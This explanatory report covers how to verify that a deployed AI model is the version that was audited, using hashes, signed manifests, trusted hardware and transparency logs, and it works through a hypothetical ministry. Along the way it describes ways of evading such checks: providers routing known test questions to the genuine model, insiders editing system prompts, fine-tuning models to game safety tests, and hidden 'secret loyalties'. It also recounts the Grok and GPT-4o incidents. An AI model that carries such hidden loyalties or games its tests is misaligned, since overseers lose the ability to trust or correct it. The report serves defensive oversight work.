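# Verifying that a deployed AI model is the one that was audited

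## What has to be shown, to whom, and against whom

In an audit of an AI model, someone other than the model's maker examines its behavior to see what it refuses to do, whether it treats similar people alike, and what it could help a malicious user achieve. The findings apply to a deployed model only if it is the same version that the auditor examined, and the people who receive its output cannot tell whether it is. A citizen who gets a letter drafted by an AI model sees only the letter, which reads much the same whether it came from the audited model, a cheaper copy, or a copy that an engineer altered last week.

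An imaginary ministry uses an AI model to answer citizens' questions and to draft decisions on benefit claims. The model takes up 400 GB and gives one million answers a day, or eleven to twelve a second. The company that made the model is the developer, and the ministry, which controls the machines, is the operator. The auditor examined the model before launch and found, among other things, that it refuses to sort citizens by their political views. The verifier later checks that the running model is the audited one. The model is big, but the weights of the largest models take up several terabytes, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI of a meeting about evidence of this kind.

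The verifier could be the auditor on a second visit, a court, a parliamentary committee, or the developer, if it suspects its customer of tampering. Their access varies widely. A committee may have the right to enter the building, while a citizen has only the letter. The developer has its own copy of the model to compare with, but the committee will probably never get one because the file is a trade secret and perhaps also a state secret. The evidence therefore often has to persuade someone who isn't allowed to inspect the model.

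### What counts as the audited version

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. If each takes 16 bits, the ministry's file holds 200 billion of them. Inference means running the trained model to produce an answer. The machines turn a request into numbers, combine these with the weights, and build the answer one word fragment at a time, usually picking each at random from the likelier ones. The same model can therefore give two different answers to the same question, which makes it harder to check the model by repeating a question.

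Quantization means storing the weights with fewer bits. At 8 bits the ministry's file shrinks to about 200 GB, at 4 bits to about 100, and the model needs less hardware and often runs faster. But quantization also rounds the weights, which changes the model slightly. This change is hard to detect from outside. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from the text of their quantized copies, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance. An audit's findings may well still hold after quantization, but nobody can know that without testing the quantized model.

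A model's answers also depend on more than its weights. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator puts in front of every request and that users normally do not see. By adding one sentence to it, the ministry could make its model treat applicants from a particular district as likely frauds without changing a single bit of the 400 GB file. *CertClaim* (2026), a proposal for checking which model stands behind a coding service, adds the random sampling settings, the reasoning mode and the numerical format to the list of things a provider controls. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) adds the documents the model can search, the filters against misuse, the serving software and the hardware. The same weights can therefore behave differently by region, type of customer or date, as *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) points out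 in arguing for audits of whole systems. So the audited version has to mean the exact weights, settings and surrounding software to which the findings apply, and substitution means answering with anything else while claiming to use that version.

A public model name determines none of this. In April 2025 the AI company OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, users noticed that it had become oddly agreeable, and the company rolled the change back within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, as Ristea and Mavroudis recount, so researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier could not know whether their results still held. Ristea and Mavroudis define the missing property, stability, as follows. Let r(i; c) be the configuration that a name i refers to in a context c, where the context is a time, a place or a user. The name is stable over a set of contexts C if r(i; c) is the same configuration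 for every c in C. If the name is not stable, a later verifier cannot use it to identify the system that the auditor examined.

They then tested the most detailed label available, a "system fingerprint" that OpenAI attached to answers to identify the configuration that produced them. From March to May 2026 they sent one fixed prompt with fixed settings to six model names, 69,600 requests in all, and got between 37 and 223 different fingerprints per name. Some of the names included a date and were supposed to refer to frozen versions, but even for these the most common fingerprint appeared on less than a fifth of the answers. This does not prove that the weights changed, because OpenAI has not published exactly what the field means, and a different set of machines may be enough to alter it. But a customer who sees a new fingerprint can't tell whether the change is harmless or serious.

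Deployed models can change even more over a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested four models for bias in investment decisions in September 2025. Twelve months later, their providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the access route that the audit used. The fourth was still available under the same name and still favored founders from elite universities, but that advantage had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size, so the audit's figure was out of date.

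Facchini leaves out organisations that hold the weights and run the model themselves, because they decide when it changes. The ministry is one of these. That control helps an operator who wants to stay within its audit, but it is the central problem for anyone with reason to doubt the operator, because the party under examination can change the model at will.

### Who would run something else

The mildest adversary wants to save money. Suppose the ministry pays a company to run the model. The company promises the audited version, bills for it, and serves a smaller or quantized one. Cai and colleagues state the test formally. Write P_spec(y|x) for the probability that the promised model gives answer y to request x, and P_actual(y|x) for the same probability in the service as it really runs. The provider is honest if

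P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for every request x that users are likely to send.

This is a looser standard than identity with the audited version. A model with a hidden reaction to one rare phrase could satisfy it on every request that anyone thinks of trying. It is loose enough, too, for a dishonest provider to play games. The provider can send only part of the traffic to the cheap model, or recognise well-known test questions and route those to the genuine one. What limits this adversary is arithmetic: swapping a handful of the million daily answers saves nothing, so the cheating has to be widespread to be worth the trouble. (Some of it may not even be cheating in spirit. A provider under heavy load may reroute requests to whatever has room.)

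The adversary may instead be an insider, such as an engineer with access to the machines who edits the system prompt or replaces the weights with a version that favours certain applicants. The insider may need to change only a few answers. In this case the ministry's leadership is on the verifier's side and will pay for good checks. AI companies have the same worry about their own staff, so they have a selfish reason to build the tools. FAR.AI notes in *AViD Workshop 2026* that Anthropic has committed to a prototype of "provable inference", a way of signing a model's outputs so that others can attribute them to a specific set of weights.

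Another adversary is an operator with official authority who wants the model without its audited limits, such as a minister who wants to sort citizens by their political views despite those limits. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe such people in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They argue that even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders, and that replacing them with AI systems that obey a single person would remove that check. A head of state could demand unrestricted access on grounds of national security, or a chief executive on grounds of productivity, and employees would find it hard to stop either. The unrestricted version may already exist, since staff at AI companies use "helpful-only" models with few safety guardrails.

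The three authors also discuss how a system could change after an audit. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, typically on a few examples) could remove the guardrails of a widely deployed system or give it a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve someone other than the people it appears to serve. They suggest logging all fine-tuning or automatically testing models after it, but note that someone could fine-tune a model to game the tests. They want auditors to have enough access to confirm that a company's disclosures are accurate. To prevent tampering inside a company, they propose dividing the work among teams, reviewing code, and having security that holds even against senior executives. They concede that a leader bent on power could remove many of these safeguards, though this would become increasingly hard once other people depend on them.

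The paper offers only arguments and invented scenarios, and they concern AI systems well beyond those that existed when it appeared in April 2025. But the minister needs only a second model and an order to the technicians to make the swap. Unlike the cost-cutting company or the rogue engineer, the minister can also appoint the administrators, classify the logs and send the inspectors home. Any method that relies on the operator's good faith fails against the minister.

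### Hashes, signatures and commitments

The technical answers share a few cryptographic tools, and a one-character file is enough to explain them. Say the ministry keeps a settings file that contains 1 if the model's misuse filter is on and 0 if it is off.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that in practice changes whenever the file changes. SHA-256, a common method for computing hashes, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whether the file is one character or 400 GB. The hash of "1" begins with 6b86b273 and the hash of "0" with 5feceb66, so the hashes look unrelated even though the files are nearly alike. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one. An auditor who recorded the hash can hash the file again a year later and compare the 64 characters.

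A hash alone doesn't show who vouches for it, so the auditor adds a digital signature. The auditor computes the signature from the hash and a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature is valid for that hash, but nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key. If the ministry later edits the record, the signature will no longer be valid. The scheme depends on keeping the private key secret, because anyone who steals it can sign anything as the auditor.

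Sometimes the ministry has to fix a value now and keep it secret for a while, perhaps because news of the filter would help people get around it. A commitment does this: it is a published value that fixes data without revealing it, so that the owner cannot later claim the data was different. Publishing the plain hash would fix the setting but hide nothing. There are only two possible files, so any outsider can hash both and see which one gives 6b86b273. The cure is a salt, a long random number that the ministry joins to the setting before hashing:

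commitment = hash(salt, setting)

The ministry publishes the commitment and keeps the salt secret. An outsider now has to guess the salt as well as the setting, and a 256-bit salt has 2^256 possible values. When the ministry later reveals the salt and the setting, anyone can recompute the hash. To pass off a 0 as a 1, the ministry would have to find another salt that produces the same commitment, which is as infeasible as forging the hash of a file. Large files can need a salt too. If the ministry runs a model whose weights anyone can download, outsiders can identify it from an unsalted hash by hashing the public candidates and comparing the results.

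### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"The ministry runs the audited model" can mean any of these:

1. The right file is on the ministry's disks.
2. The machines loaded that file.
3. This particular answer came from it.
4. Nothing else is running.

To verify which model is stored on the disks, an inspector only has to hash the file and compare the result with the value the auditor signed. This is the least useful claim to verify, because the audited file can stay on a disk for years while the machines run a different one.

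A machine loads a model when it starts and copies the weights into its working memory. The usual evidence of loading is remote attestation, a report signed by the hardware. It does not show whether citizens' requests ever reach the machine that made the report.

To show that the audited version produced a particular answer, the verifier needs evidence about that answer. A trusted machine can repeat the computation, or the operator can supply an inference proof, which is a cryptographic proof that a committed model produced the answer. The evidence must also cover the system prompt, because the audited weights may have been run with the wrong instructions. It covers only the answers that the verifier gets to examine.

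Showing that no other model is running means accounting for every machine the ministry can use, including any it has never mentioned. Even a million flawless answers a day from one model are no evidence against a second model in another building that serves only the minister.

The adversaries need to break different claims. The cost-cutting company has to falsify a large share of the answers, so checks on randomly chosen answers should detect it. Checks on loading and on answers both help against the engineer, provided that someone else runs them, though a sample can miss a handful of altered answers. The minister can leave the public service unchanged and run the unrestricted model elsewhere. Checks on the stored file, on loading and on citizens' answers would then all pass without any falsification.

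None of the four claims means that the model behaves well. Ristea and Mavroudis compare this to ordinary software, where a version number or hash lets people check whether they have the program with a known flaw but doesn't repair the flaw. Audits miss things, and Forethought is particularly worried about secret loyalties introduced during development, long before procurement, in systems built to pass the safety tests. If the ministry's model had such a loyalty, flawless verification would show only that the same model, hidden loyalty included, produced all one million answers.

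## Recording exactly what was audited

For its findings to still be usable in a year, an auditor has to write down what it is testing before it starts. This record is usually a manifest, a signed list of every component of the audited version and each component's hash. Hashing the files is easy, but it is hard to make sure the list is complete. If the auditor leaves out a component, the operator can change it later and every recorded hash will still match.

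### The manifest, item by item

The first items to record are the weight files. Developers usually split a large model into many files, and the manifest needs the path, size and hash of every one, because the operator could replace any file it omits without being detected.

The tokenizer is a table that cuts text into fragments, called tokens, and gives each one a number. If someone swapped two entries in the table, the model would receive a different word from the one the citizen typed, even though its weights were unchanged. A configuration file tells the software how to assemble the weights and how much text the model can take in at once. If someone lowered that limit, the software might cut off the last pages of a long benefit claim.

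The number format needs its own entry even if the auditor has hashed the weights, because software can round the weights to fewer bits while loading them, without changing the file on disk. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) compared copies of a small model at 2, 4 and 8 bits. On multiple-choice questions, the 4-bit copy got 56.2% right and the 8-bit copy 57.5%, counting only answers that the scoring program could read. The 2-bit copy did worse, mostly because it gave more unreadable answers. The 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit copies gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic answers out of 500, which is no real difference. Rounding to 4 bits did little harm on these tests, but none of them tested anything like the ministry model's refusal to sort citizens by their political views.

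Fine-tuning often produces an adapter, a small set of add-on weights that the software combines with the main ones, instead of a whole new model. An operator could load an adapter and change the model's behavior without changing the hashes of any of the 80 weight files, so the manifest should list the adapters in use or state that there are none.

The refusal to sort citizens may come from the weights, from a line in the system prompt, or from a filter, often a second, smaller model that screens requests and answers. An auditor who sees only the answers can't always tell which. If the manifest omits the filter, the ministry can switch it off and the refusal may disappear. The manifest therefore needs the full text of the system prompt, the filter's weights and settings, and the chat template, which is the pattern that wraps each message before the model reads it. *Inference-Time Backdoors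 via Chat Templates* (2026) reports that GGUF, a common file format for models, stores the template in the same file as the weights, and that the template loads automatically. A hash of the whole file therefore covers the template, unlike a hash of the weights alone.

Tools are the programs and databases that the model can use. If the auditor tested a model that could only read the benefits register, and the ministry later lets it write decisions there, the audit provides little evidence about how the model will behave with that new access. A live database is hard to identify by its hash, because the hash changes every day along with the contents. The auditor can record which database the model used and who may edit it, and keep a copy of whatever the model retrieved during the tests.

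If the manifest omits the sampling settings, the operator can make the model choose unlikely tokens more often, which may produce kinds of answers that the auditor never saw. Schnabl and colleagues ran one 4-bit model in three hardware setups and got scores of 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% on the same test. They attribute the differences to random sampling. They list a fixed seed, the number that starts the random generator, so the seed was apparently not enough to make the results repeatable across machines.

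The last item to record is the inference software, which runs the model. A new version can round intermediate results differently or change the default for any setting the manifest doesn't fix. The auditor can package the software as a single file and hash it.

### The Grok incident

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to its answers to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, bypassing the company's review process for prompt changes. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* (2025) includes the company's full statement.

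If that account is right, the weights on May 14 had the same hash as the day before, and an inspector who checked only the weights would have passed Grok while it was giving these answers. But the account comes only from xAI. The company didn't name the person or give the technical details of the change, and outsiders had no recorded hash for comparison.

xAI promised a monitoring team around the clock and began publishing Grok's system prompts, which would let the public see every change. Two months later Grok posted antisemitic remarks. The cause, xAI said in a statement quoted in Wccftech's *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage echoing extremist posts* (2025), was an update to code upstream of the bot, "independent of the underlying language model". The company also quoted part of the system prompt that it blamed. Simon Willison, a software developer who follows such systems,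 looked for that text in the history of the published prompts and couldn't find it. He blamed the company's manual process for publishing them. Whatever the reason, readers of the public list had not been reading everything that Grok received.

### Hashing 400 GB in pieces

With an ordinary hash, a verifier has to read all of a 400 GB file to check any part of it. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the file in small blocks and then hashing the hashes. Linux uses Merkle trees to protect files and disks, and the kernel documentation page *fs-verity* recommends SHA-256 with 4,096-byte blocks.

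At that size the ministry's weights, treated as one file, make 400,000,000,000 / 4,096 = 97,656,250 blocks. Each hash takes up 32 bytes, so 128 of them fit into a new block of 4,096 bytes. The software hashes these new blocks in turn, packs the results into blocks again, and continues until only one block is left:

| Level | Blocks of hashes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 762,940 |
| 2 | 5,961 |
| 3 | 47 |
| 4 | 1 |

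The hash of that last block is the root. The four levels together take up 3.15 GB, about 0.8% of the file.

Now suppose a verifier who knows the root wants to check one block of weights. The operator hands over the block and the four blocks of hashes that lie on the path from it to the root. The verifier then does the following:

1. Hash the block of weights and compare the result with its entry in the level 1 block.
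2. Hash the level 1 block and compare the result with its entry in the level 2 block.
3. Do the same for levels 2 and 3.
4. Hash the level 4 block and compare the result with the root.

That takes five hashes and about 20 KB of data. If the operator has changed a single bit of the weights, the first comparison fails. The operator could alter the level 1 entry to match, but then the second comparison fails, and so on up to the root. The root must come from a source the verifier trusts because no higher hash authenticates it, as the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* warns. The auditor's signature on the root can provide that trust.

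The number of blocks the verifier should check depends on how much of the model may have changed. If a fraction f of the blocks has changed, a random sample of n blocks will miss the change with probability (1 − f)^n. A quantized copy differs almost everywhere, so checking one block is usually enough. If fine-tuning has changed 1% of the blocks, a sample of 459 will miss the change less than 1% of the time. But if somebody has changed just one block, a sample of 459 has about one chance in 213,000 of including it. Only a full check catches that reliably, which takes only 200 seconds on a machine that reads and hashes 2 GB a second. Sampling is more useful when the weights are secret, because the developer can show a verifier 459 blocks, less than 2 MB, without revealing the rest of the model.

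The auditor also has to record how it computed the hash. The root alone is ambiguous, since a file containing only the level 4 block would have the same root as the 400 GB file. Linux therefore hashes the root together with the file's size and the settings of the tree. A verifier who runs plain SHA-256 on the same file will get a different value and may raise a false alarm.

### What a signed model proves

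The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a software industry body, has a standard format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The format lists every file in a bundle with its hash, and one digital signature covers the whole list, so nobody can combine the signed weights with a different tokenizer and still pass the check. Signing doesn't alter the model because the signature is in a separate file.

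The signer can use an organisation's certificates, a key it generated itself, or Sigstore, a service that links a signature to a login identity and records it in a public log. Since March 2025, the chip maker NVIDIA has used the format to sign all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* (2025). OpenSSF wants users to check the signature when a model is uploaded, when it is selected for deployment, and each time it is used.

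A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this list and that the files still match it. If the signer generated the key themselves, the verifier needs separate evidence of whose key it is. Google (2025), which helped develop the signing software, also assumes that nobody has compromised the infrastructure used to train the model. If an engineer tampers with the weights before the developer signs them, the altered model will still get a valid signature.

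The signature also doesn't show that anyone has audited the model. Maruseac and colleagues say they still want to add compliance information, and Google says it still wants to add evaluation results.

The checking command also poses a smaller risk because it lets the user exclude files. The command in IBM's *Signature verification*, a guide for users of the company's Granite models, excludes some version-control files, which should be harmless because the model doesn't need them to run. But an operator who could choose the exclusions might add the configuration file, and the check would still succeed even if that file had been changed. The verifier should therefore set the exclusions itself.

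Two signatures make sense for the ministry. The developer signs the weights, tokenizer and configuration, which shows where they came from. The system prompt, filter rules and sampling settings are the ministry's own, so the auditor saves them in the same folder as the developer's files and signs the whole folder.

### Tying the result to the hash

The simplest way to connect an audit with a model is for the auditor to include the manifest's hash in its report and sign the report. Readers then have to trust that the auditor tested the files it hashed. This method also requires the developer to hand over the weights, which many developers are unwilling to do. Auditors, in turn, need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer who sees them in advance can train the model to pass.

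Schnabl and colleagues designed Attestable Audits, a three-step process, for this situation. The work takes place inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner and can report what was loaded into it.

The first step, preparation, is optional. The TEE starts from publicly available software, creates a fresh encryption key and issues a signed report that links the key to that software. The developer checks the report and sends in the model, encrypted so that only the TEE can read it. The TEE quantizes the model, hashes both versions and publishes a signed statement that one is a quantized copy of the other. This lets a developer audit the smaller copy and deploy the full model. Schnabl and colleagues treat the audit of the copy as a valid approximation, which assumes that the two versions behave similarly. The signed statement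 proves only that the copy was made from the full model.

In the audit step, the developer sends the encrypted model to a fresh TEE, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions. The TEE runs the tests in a further layer of isolation, so that malicious code in either contribution can't interfere with the rest. It then publishes a signed statement that ties together

hash(model), hash(test program and questions), result.

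The hash of the test program matters because a model's score can depend on how the program handles answers it can't read. In one of the paper's own tests, the model scored 51.4% when the program counted those answers and 57.4% when it left them out.

The last step is inference for ordinary users. A TEE fetches the earlier statements, loads the model, hashes it, and shuts down if the hash is wrong. A user sends an encrypted request and receives the answer with a signed receipt that covers the model's hash, the request, the answer and the audit result. A citizen who received a bad answer could take the receipt to a regulator as proof that an audited model produced it.

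The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated environments in Amazon's cloud. The model's 8 billion weights were stored at 4 bits each, and it answered 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it scored 51.4%, compared with 58.9% for a 16-bit version on a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that normally runs such models. On XSum, a benchmark for summarizing news articles, its summaries were somewhat further from the reference texts than the 16-bit version's. On ToxicChat, which includes attempts to provoke abusive output, 2.4% of its responses were toxic, compared with 2.6% for the 16-bit version.

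The isolated environment had to run the model on an ordinary processor, which made it slow and expensive. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 inside it, $2.61 on an ordinary processor without isolation, and $0.12 on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report that the isolated system costs 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but the second figure matches the run without isolation. By their prices, the full system costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the GPU. If the ministry's answers average 300 tokens, a million answers a day would take about 1,900 such machines, even for this model, which has a twenty-fifth as many weights as the ministry's.

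Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in isolation could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they didn't build that version. They also note that this isolation did not yet work across several GPUs, which a 400 GB model would need. Everyone has to trust the maker of the secure hardware, in this case Amazon. Repeating the audit on several makers' hardware would let each party choose which maker to trust, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the weights or the test questions.

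Because the design runs a fixed program and publishes a single combined result, an expert who audits by talking to the model for a week and following up on odd answers would have to work differently. The prototype's tests also came with their own system prompts, such as an instruction to be a knowledgeable assistant, so their results don't cover the ministry's system prompt unless the auditor builds it into the tests.

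### When the auditor has only an interface

Many auditors never receive the model file or access to a TEE. They can only send questions through an API, and the provider answers from machines they can't inspect. The provider can give them the hash of one model and answer from another. The labels returned with the answers can't replace a hash either, since OpenAI's system fingerprints changed often, even under dated model names.

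Receipts like those in Attestable Audits would solve most of this. If every answer in an audit comes with a receipt for the same model hash, the auditor knows which weights it tested, as far as it trusts the hardware. More crudely, an auditor who can visit the ministry can hash the files on a machine cut off from every network, watch the technicians start the model from them, and ask its questions there. This rules out answers from a model elsewhere, though the auditor still has to believe that the machine loaded the hashed files.

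If neither is possible, the auditor can still make a later check possible. The provider publishes a commitment to its manifest before it sees any questions, so that it can't first train a version to pass them. The auditor keeps every request and answer, along with the settings used. In a dispute, a court could order the provider to open the commitment and have an expert rerun some of the requests with the committed weights on a trusted machine. A provider that answered from a different model would run a real risk of being caught, but only if somebody has the power to make it open the commitment.

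An auditor who gets no receipts, no visit and no commitment can report only the service's address, the answers it gave between two dates, and the version the provider said it was running.

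## Publishing the record so that a changed version is noticed

A signed manifest lets a verifier check one version, but it doesn't reveal whether there are others. Suppose the ministry adds a sentence to its system prompt and finds a compliant auditor to sign a second manifest. It can show the parliamentary committee the old manifest and a machine that matches it, and show a court's expert the new manifest and a machine that matches that one. Both signatures are valid and all the hashes match, so neither the committee nor the expert learns that there are two versions unless they compare manifests.

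The remedy is a transparency log, a single public list that everyone checks. Its keeper can add entries, but nobody can remove or alter one without being noticed. If verifiers accept only manifests that are in the log, the ministry has to publish the second manifest there before they will accept it, and the committee can then find it.

### How a transparency log works

Engineers first built these logs for the web. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate authority, a company that issues certificates vouching for websites' encryption keys. If the authority vouches for an impostor's key, the impostor can pose as the bank, and the bank may never find out. Certificate Transparency puts certificates into public logs, where the bank can look for any in its name that it didn't request. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes version 2.0 of the system and notes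 that it would work for any kind of data.

For the ministry's manifests, it would work like this:

1. **Entry.** The auditor submits the signed manifest. The log keeper returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to include the manifest, and adds it to the end of the list.
2. **Signed tree head.** The log keeper builds a Merkle tree over the entries, like the one for the weights but joining only two hashes at each step, and signs the root together with the number of entries.
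3. **Inclusion proof.** A verifier who has the manifest and the tree head asks for the few hashes that connect them, recomputes the root and compares. In a log with a million entries that takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.
4. **Consistency proof.** A verifier who kept last month's tree head asks for proof that today's log begins with the same entries in the same order. For a million entries this takes at most 21 hashes.
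5. **Witnesses.** Independent organisations check each new tree head against the last one they saw and add their own signatures if it is consistent.

If the log keeper has signed a timestamp but can't produce the inclusion proof later, the timestamp is evidence against it.

Sigstore, the signing service that developers can use for AI models, applies the same design to software. Its log, Rekor, records signatures, so developers can search it for signatures in their names that they didn't make. Google keeps a log for the system images of its Pixel phones. Its *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* credits Certificate Transparency with greatly reducing the number of wrongly issued certificates.

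### Two histories from one log

Suppose the ministry runs the log itself. Entries 1 and 2 are manifests that everyone has seen, with hashes A and B. In May the ministry changes its system prompt. Citizens' software accepts only logged versions, so the ministry has to log the new manifest, but it doesn't want the committee to see it. It therefore keeps two lists. The third entry on the committee's list is a harmless confirmation of the old version, with hash C. The third entry on the citizens' list is the new manifest, with hash C*. Writing h(x, y) for the hash of x and y joined together, the two roots are

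committee: R = h(h(A, B), C)

citizens: R* = h(h(A, B), C*)

The ministry signs both. Each side can ask for an inclusion proof for its own third entry and get a correct one, so neither side notices a problem on its own.

Now a citizens' group sends its tree head to the committee. The group's tree head and the committee's both cover three entries and carry the ministry's signature, but their roots differ. An honest log has only one root for its first three entries, so the two signed tree heads prove the fraud to anyone.

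The ministry might try to escape by adding a fourth entry, with hash D, to the citizens' list before the two sides compare. The citizens' root is then h(h(A, B), h(C*, D)). The committee asks for a consistency proof from its three entries to the citizens' four. The proof must consist of three hashes x, y and z for which

h(z, x) = R and h(z, h(x, y)) = h(h(A, B), h(C*, D)).

In practice, different inputs have different hashes, so x must be C to satisfy the first equation and C* to satisfy the second. C and C* are different, so the ministry can't supply the proof. Adding more entries doesn't help, because the third entries in the two lists will always be different.

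All this depends on the two sides comparing what they have. Laurie and colleagues concede that a dishonest log can evade their checks by showing different clients different views, and they advise treating each log as a trusted third party. Witnesses reduce the need for that trust. If there are four witnesses and citizens' software accepts a tree head only when at least three have signed it, the ministry would need three signatures for each history. Any two groups of three out of four share at least two members, and an honest witness won't sign both histories, so the ministry would have to corrupt two of the four. It helps if the minister can't appoint the witnesses. A university, a court, a newspaper and a foreign data protection agency would be harder to pressure than four departments of the same government.

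A witness doesn't need to understand the entries, so the work can be automated. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, does a similar job for WhatsApp by checking the proofs from WhatsApp's log of users' encryption keys.

### Phones that refuse unlogged servers

Apple uses a log to control which servers can read its users' data. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service, introduced in 2024, for requests that are too demanding for a phone's own AI model. Apple publishes a measurement (a hash of the loaded software) for all the code on these servers in an append-only log. When a phone has such a request, the servers send it attestations with the measurements of the software they started. The phone looks for those measurements in the log and encrypts the request so that only servers with a match can decrypt it, even if other servers receive it.

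This is much stronger than a log that people may not consult, because every phone performs the check on every request. If Apple wanted to run a version that secretly stored users' messages, it would have to log that version for the phones to accept it. Apple also promises to publish the software images, which would let outside researchers examine that version. But it allows itself up to 90 days after the log entry to publish them, so a bad version could run for weeks before anyone outside Apple could examine it.

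Apple also makes the phones that enforce the rule. SecurityWeek reports that Apple has published source code for the component that does this, but users still have to trust that their phones run that code. Apple built the system to protect privacy, so its promise covers code. The ministry would also have to log the weights, the system prompt and the filter.

In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centers, where it runs on NVIDIA and Intel chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a new append-only ledger of every Google machine in the fleet and repeats the promise to publish all binaries. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), two engineers at Google Cloud, wrote that the new platform meets Apple's goals for security and transparency. Apple was more cautious, saying it would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a preview over the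 summer.

Meta has a similar system, Private Processing, for AI features in WhatsApp. According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025), the user's device compares the server's measurements with a third party's ledger before it connects. Cloudflare keeps the ledger, so Meta would need Cloudflare's help to rewrite it. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), a security review that Meta commissioned, confirms that the ledger holds hashes of the prompts as well as the software images.

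Meta's system also deals with outdated versions. Log entries are permanent, so an operator could go back to an old version with a known flaw and still pass an inclusion check. Meta publishes a list of revoked versions every three hours, and each signature expires after 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* (2026). The ministry would need something similar, or it could return to a version from before an auditor found a problem.

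*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, a report by the security firm Trail of Bits, rates two problems with Meta's log as high severity. The system didn't enforce the log's separate categories of entries, and outsiders couldn't rebuild the server images, which made the images harder to review. The firm also found that a malicious server could identify supposedly anonymous users by giving each one a different encryption key. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that Apple guards against this by publishing its keys in its log.

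Google's Private AI Compute gave outsiders fewer ways to check it at launch. Google said that an external auditor had validated the design and that it planned to add more means of independent checking later. The service does have a transparency log, and NCC Group (2025) reviewed the cryptography and the way the system matches software to log entries.

### Repeating the build

A log entry for a program contains the hash of the finished file. That file is hard for people to read, so reviewers prefer the source code, but then they need to know that the file was built from that code. A reproducible build gives anyone who repeats it the same output, bit for bit. A reviewer can read the source, build the program on their own machine, and compare the hash of the result with the one in the log. If the publisher added something during the build that isn't in the source, the hashes will differ.

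Ordinary software often fails this test because of incidental details of the build, such as the time of day written into the file or the order in which the disk returns files. Programmers remove such differences or record the build environment so that others can recreate it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that volunteers running continuous tests can now reproduce over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a widely used version of Linux.

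The closest equivalent for an AI model would be to train it again from the same data. This is an impractical way to check a large model's origin, because it would cost as much as the original training, and thousands of chips adding numbers in slightly different orders would produce different weights. But people can repeat the steps applied to the weights after training, including packaging and quantization.

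Packaging the model is the easy part. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models in secure hardware, published a tool that downloads a public model, puts the files in a standard layout and computes a single root hash. Anyone can run the tool and compare the result. Tinfoil reports that this took 13 minutes and 25 seconds for a 554 GB model, so the ministry's 400 GB model would take about ten minutes.

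### When quantization gives two answers

Quantization is harder, and many people run quantized models produced by third parties. The developer signs the original weights and the quantizer may sign the smaller file, but neither signature proves that the smaller file came from the original, because a dishonest quantizer can alter the model and sign the result. The obvious check is to repeat the quantization and compare hashes.

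Liu and Tsai tested whether that works by examining the 200 most downloaded collections of quantized models in the GGUF format on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Two contained no suitable files. For 148 of the other 198, outsiders could get both the original weights and any calibration data, but none of the 198 recorded the environment in which the publisher had quantized the model.

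To see how much the environment matters, they quantized the same 1.5-billion-weight model on two machines, an Apple M4 computer with the clang compiler and an x86-64 Linux computer with the gcc compiler. They used llama.cpp, a popular program for running and quantizing models, with its default settings. Ten repetitions on the same machine always produced the same file, but the files differed between the two machines for three of the four formats they tried.

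The cause is a difference in when processors round. To calculate a × b + c, a processor can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or do both operations together and round once at the end. With two significant digits, 1.2 × 1.3 + 0.88 comes to 2.5 the first way, because 1.56 becomes 1.6 before the addition, and to 2.4 the second way. Quantization software stores each block of weights as small whole numbers with a shared scale, and it tries many scales to find the one with the least error. When two scales are almost equally good, the rounding can determine which one the software picks, and that changes the stored numbers.

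One compiler setting, `-ffp-contract=off`, prevents the combined step. With it, each of the four formats gave the same results on both machines. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 with the setting and 10.744 without it, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. But llama.cpp doesn't use the setting by default, and a proposal about it was still open in September 2026.

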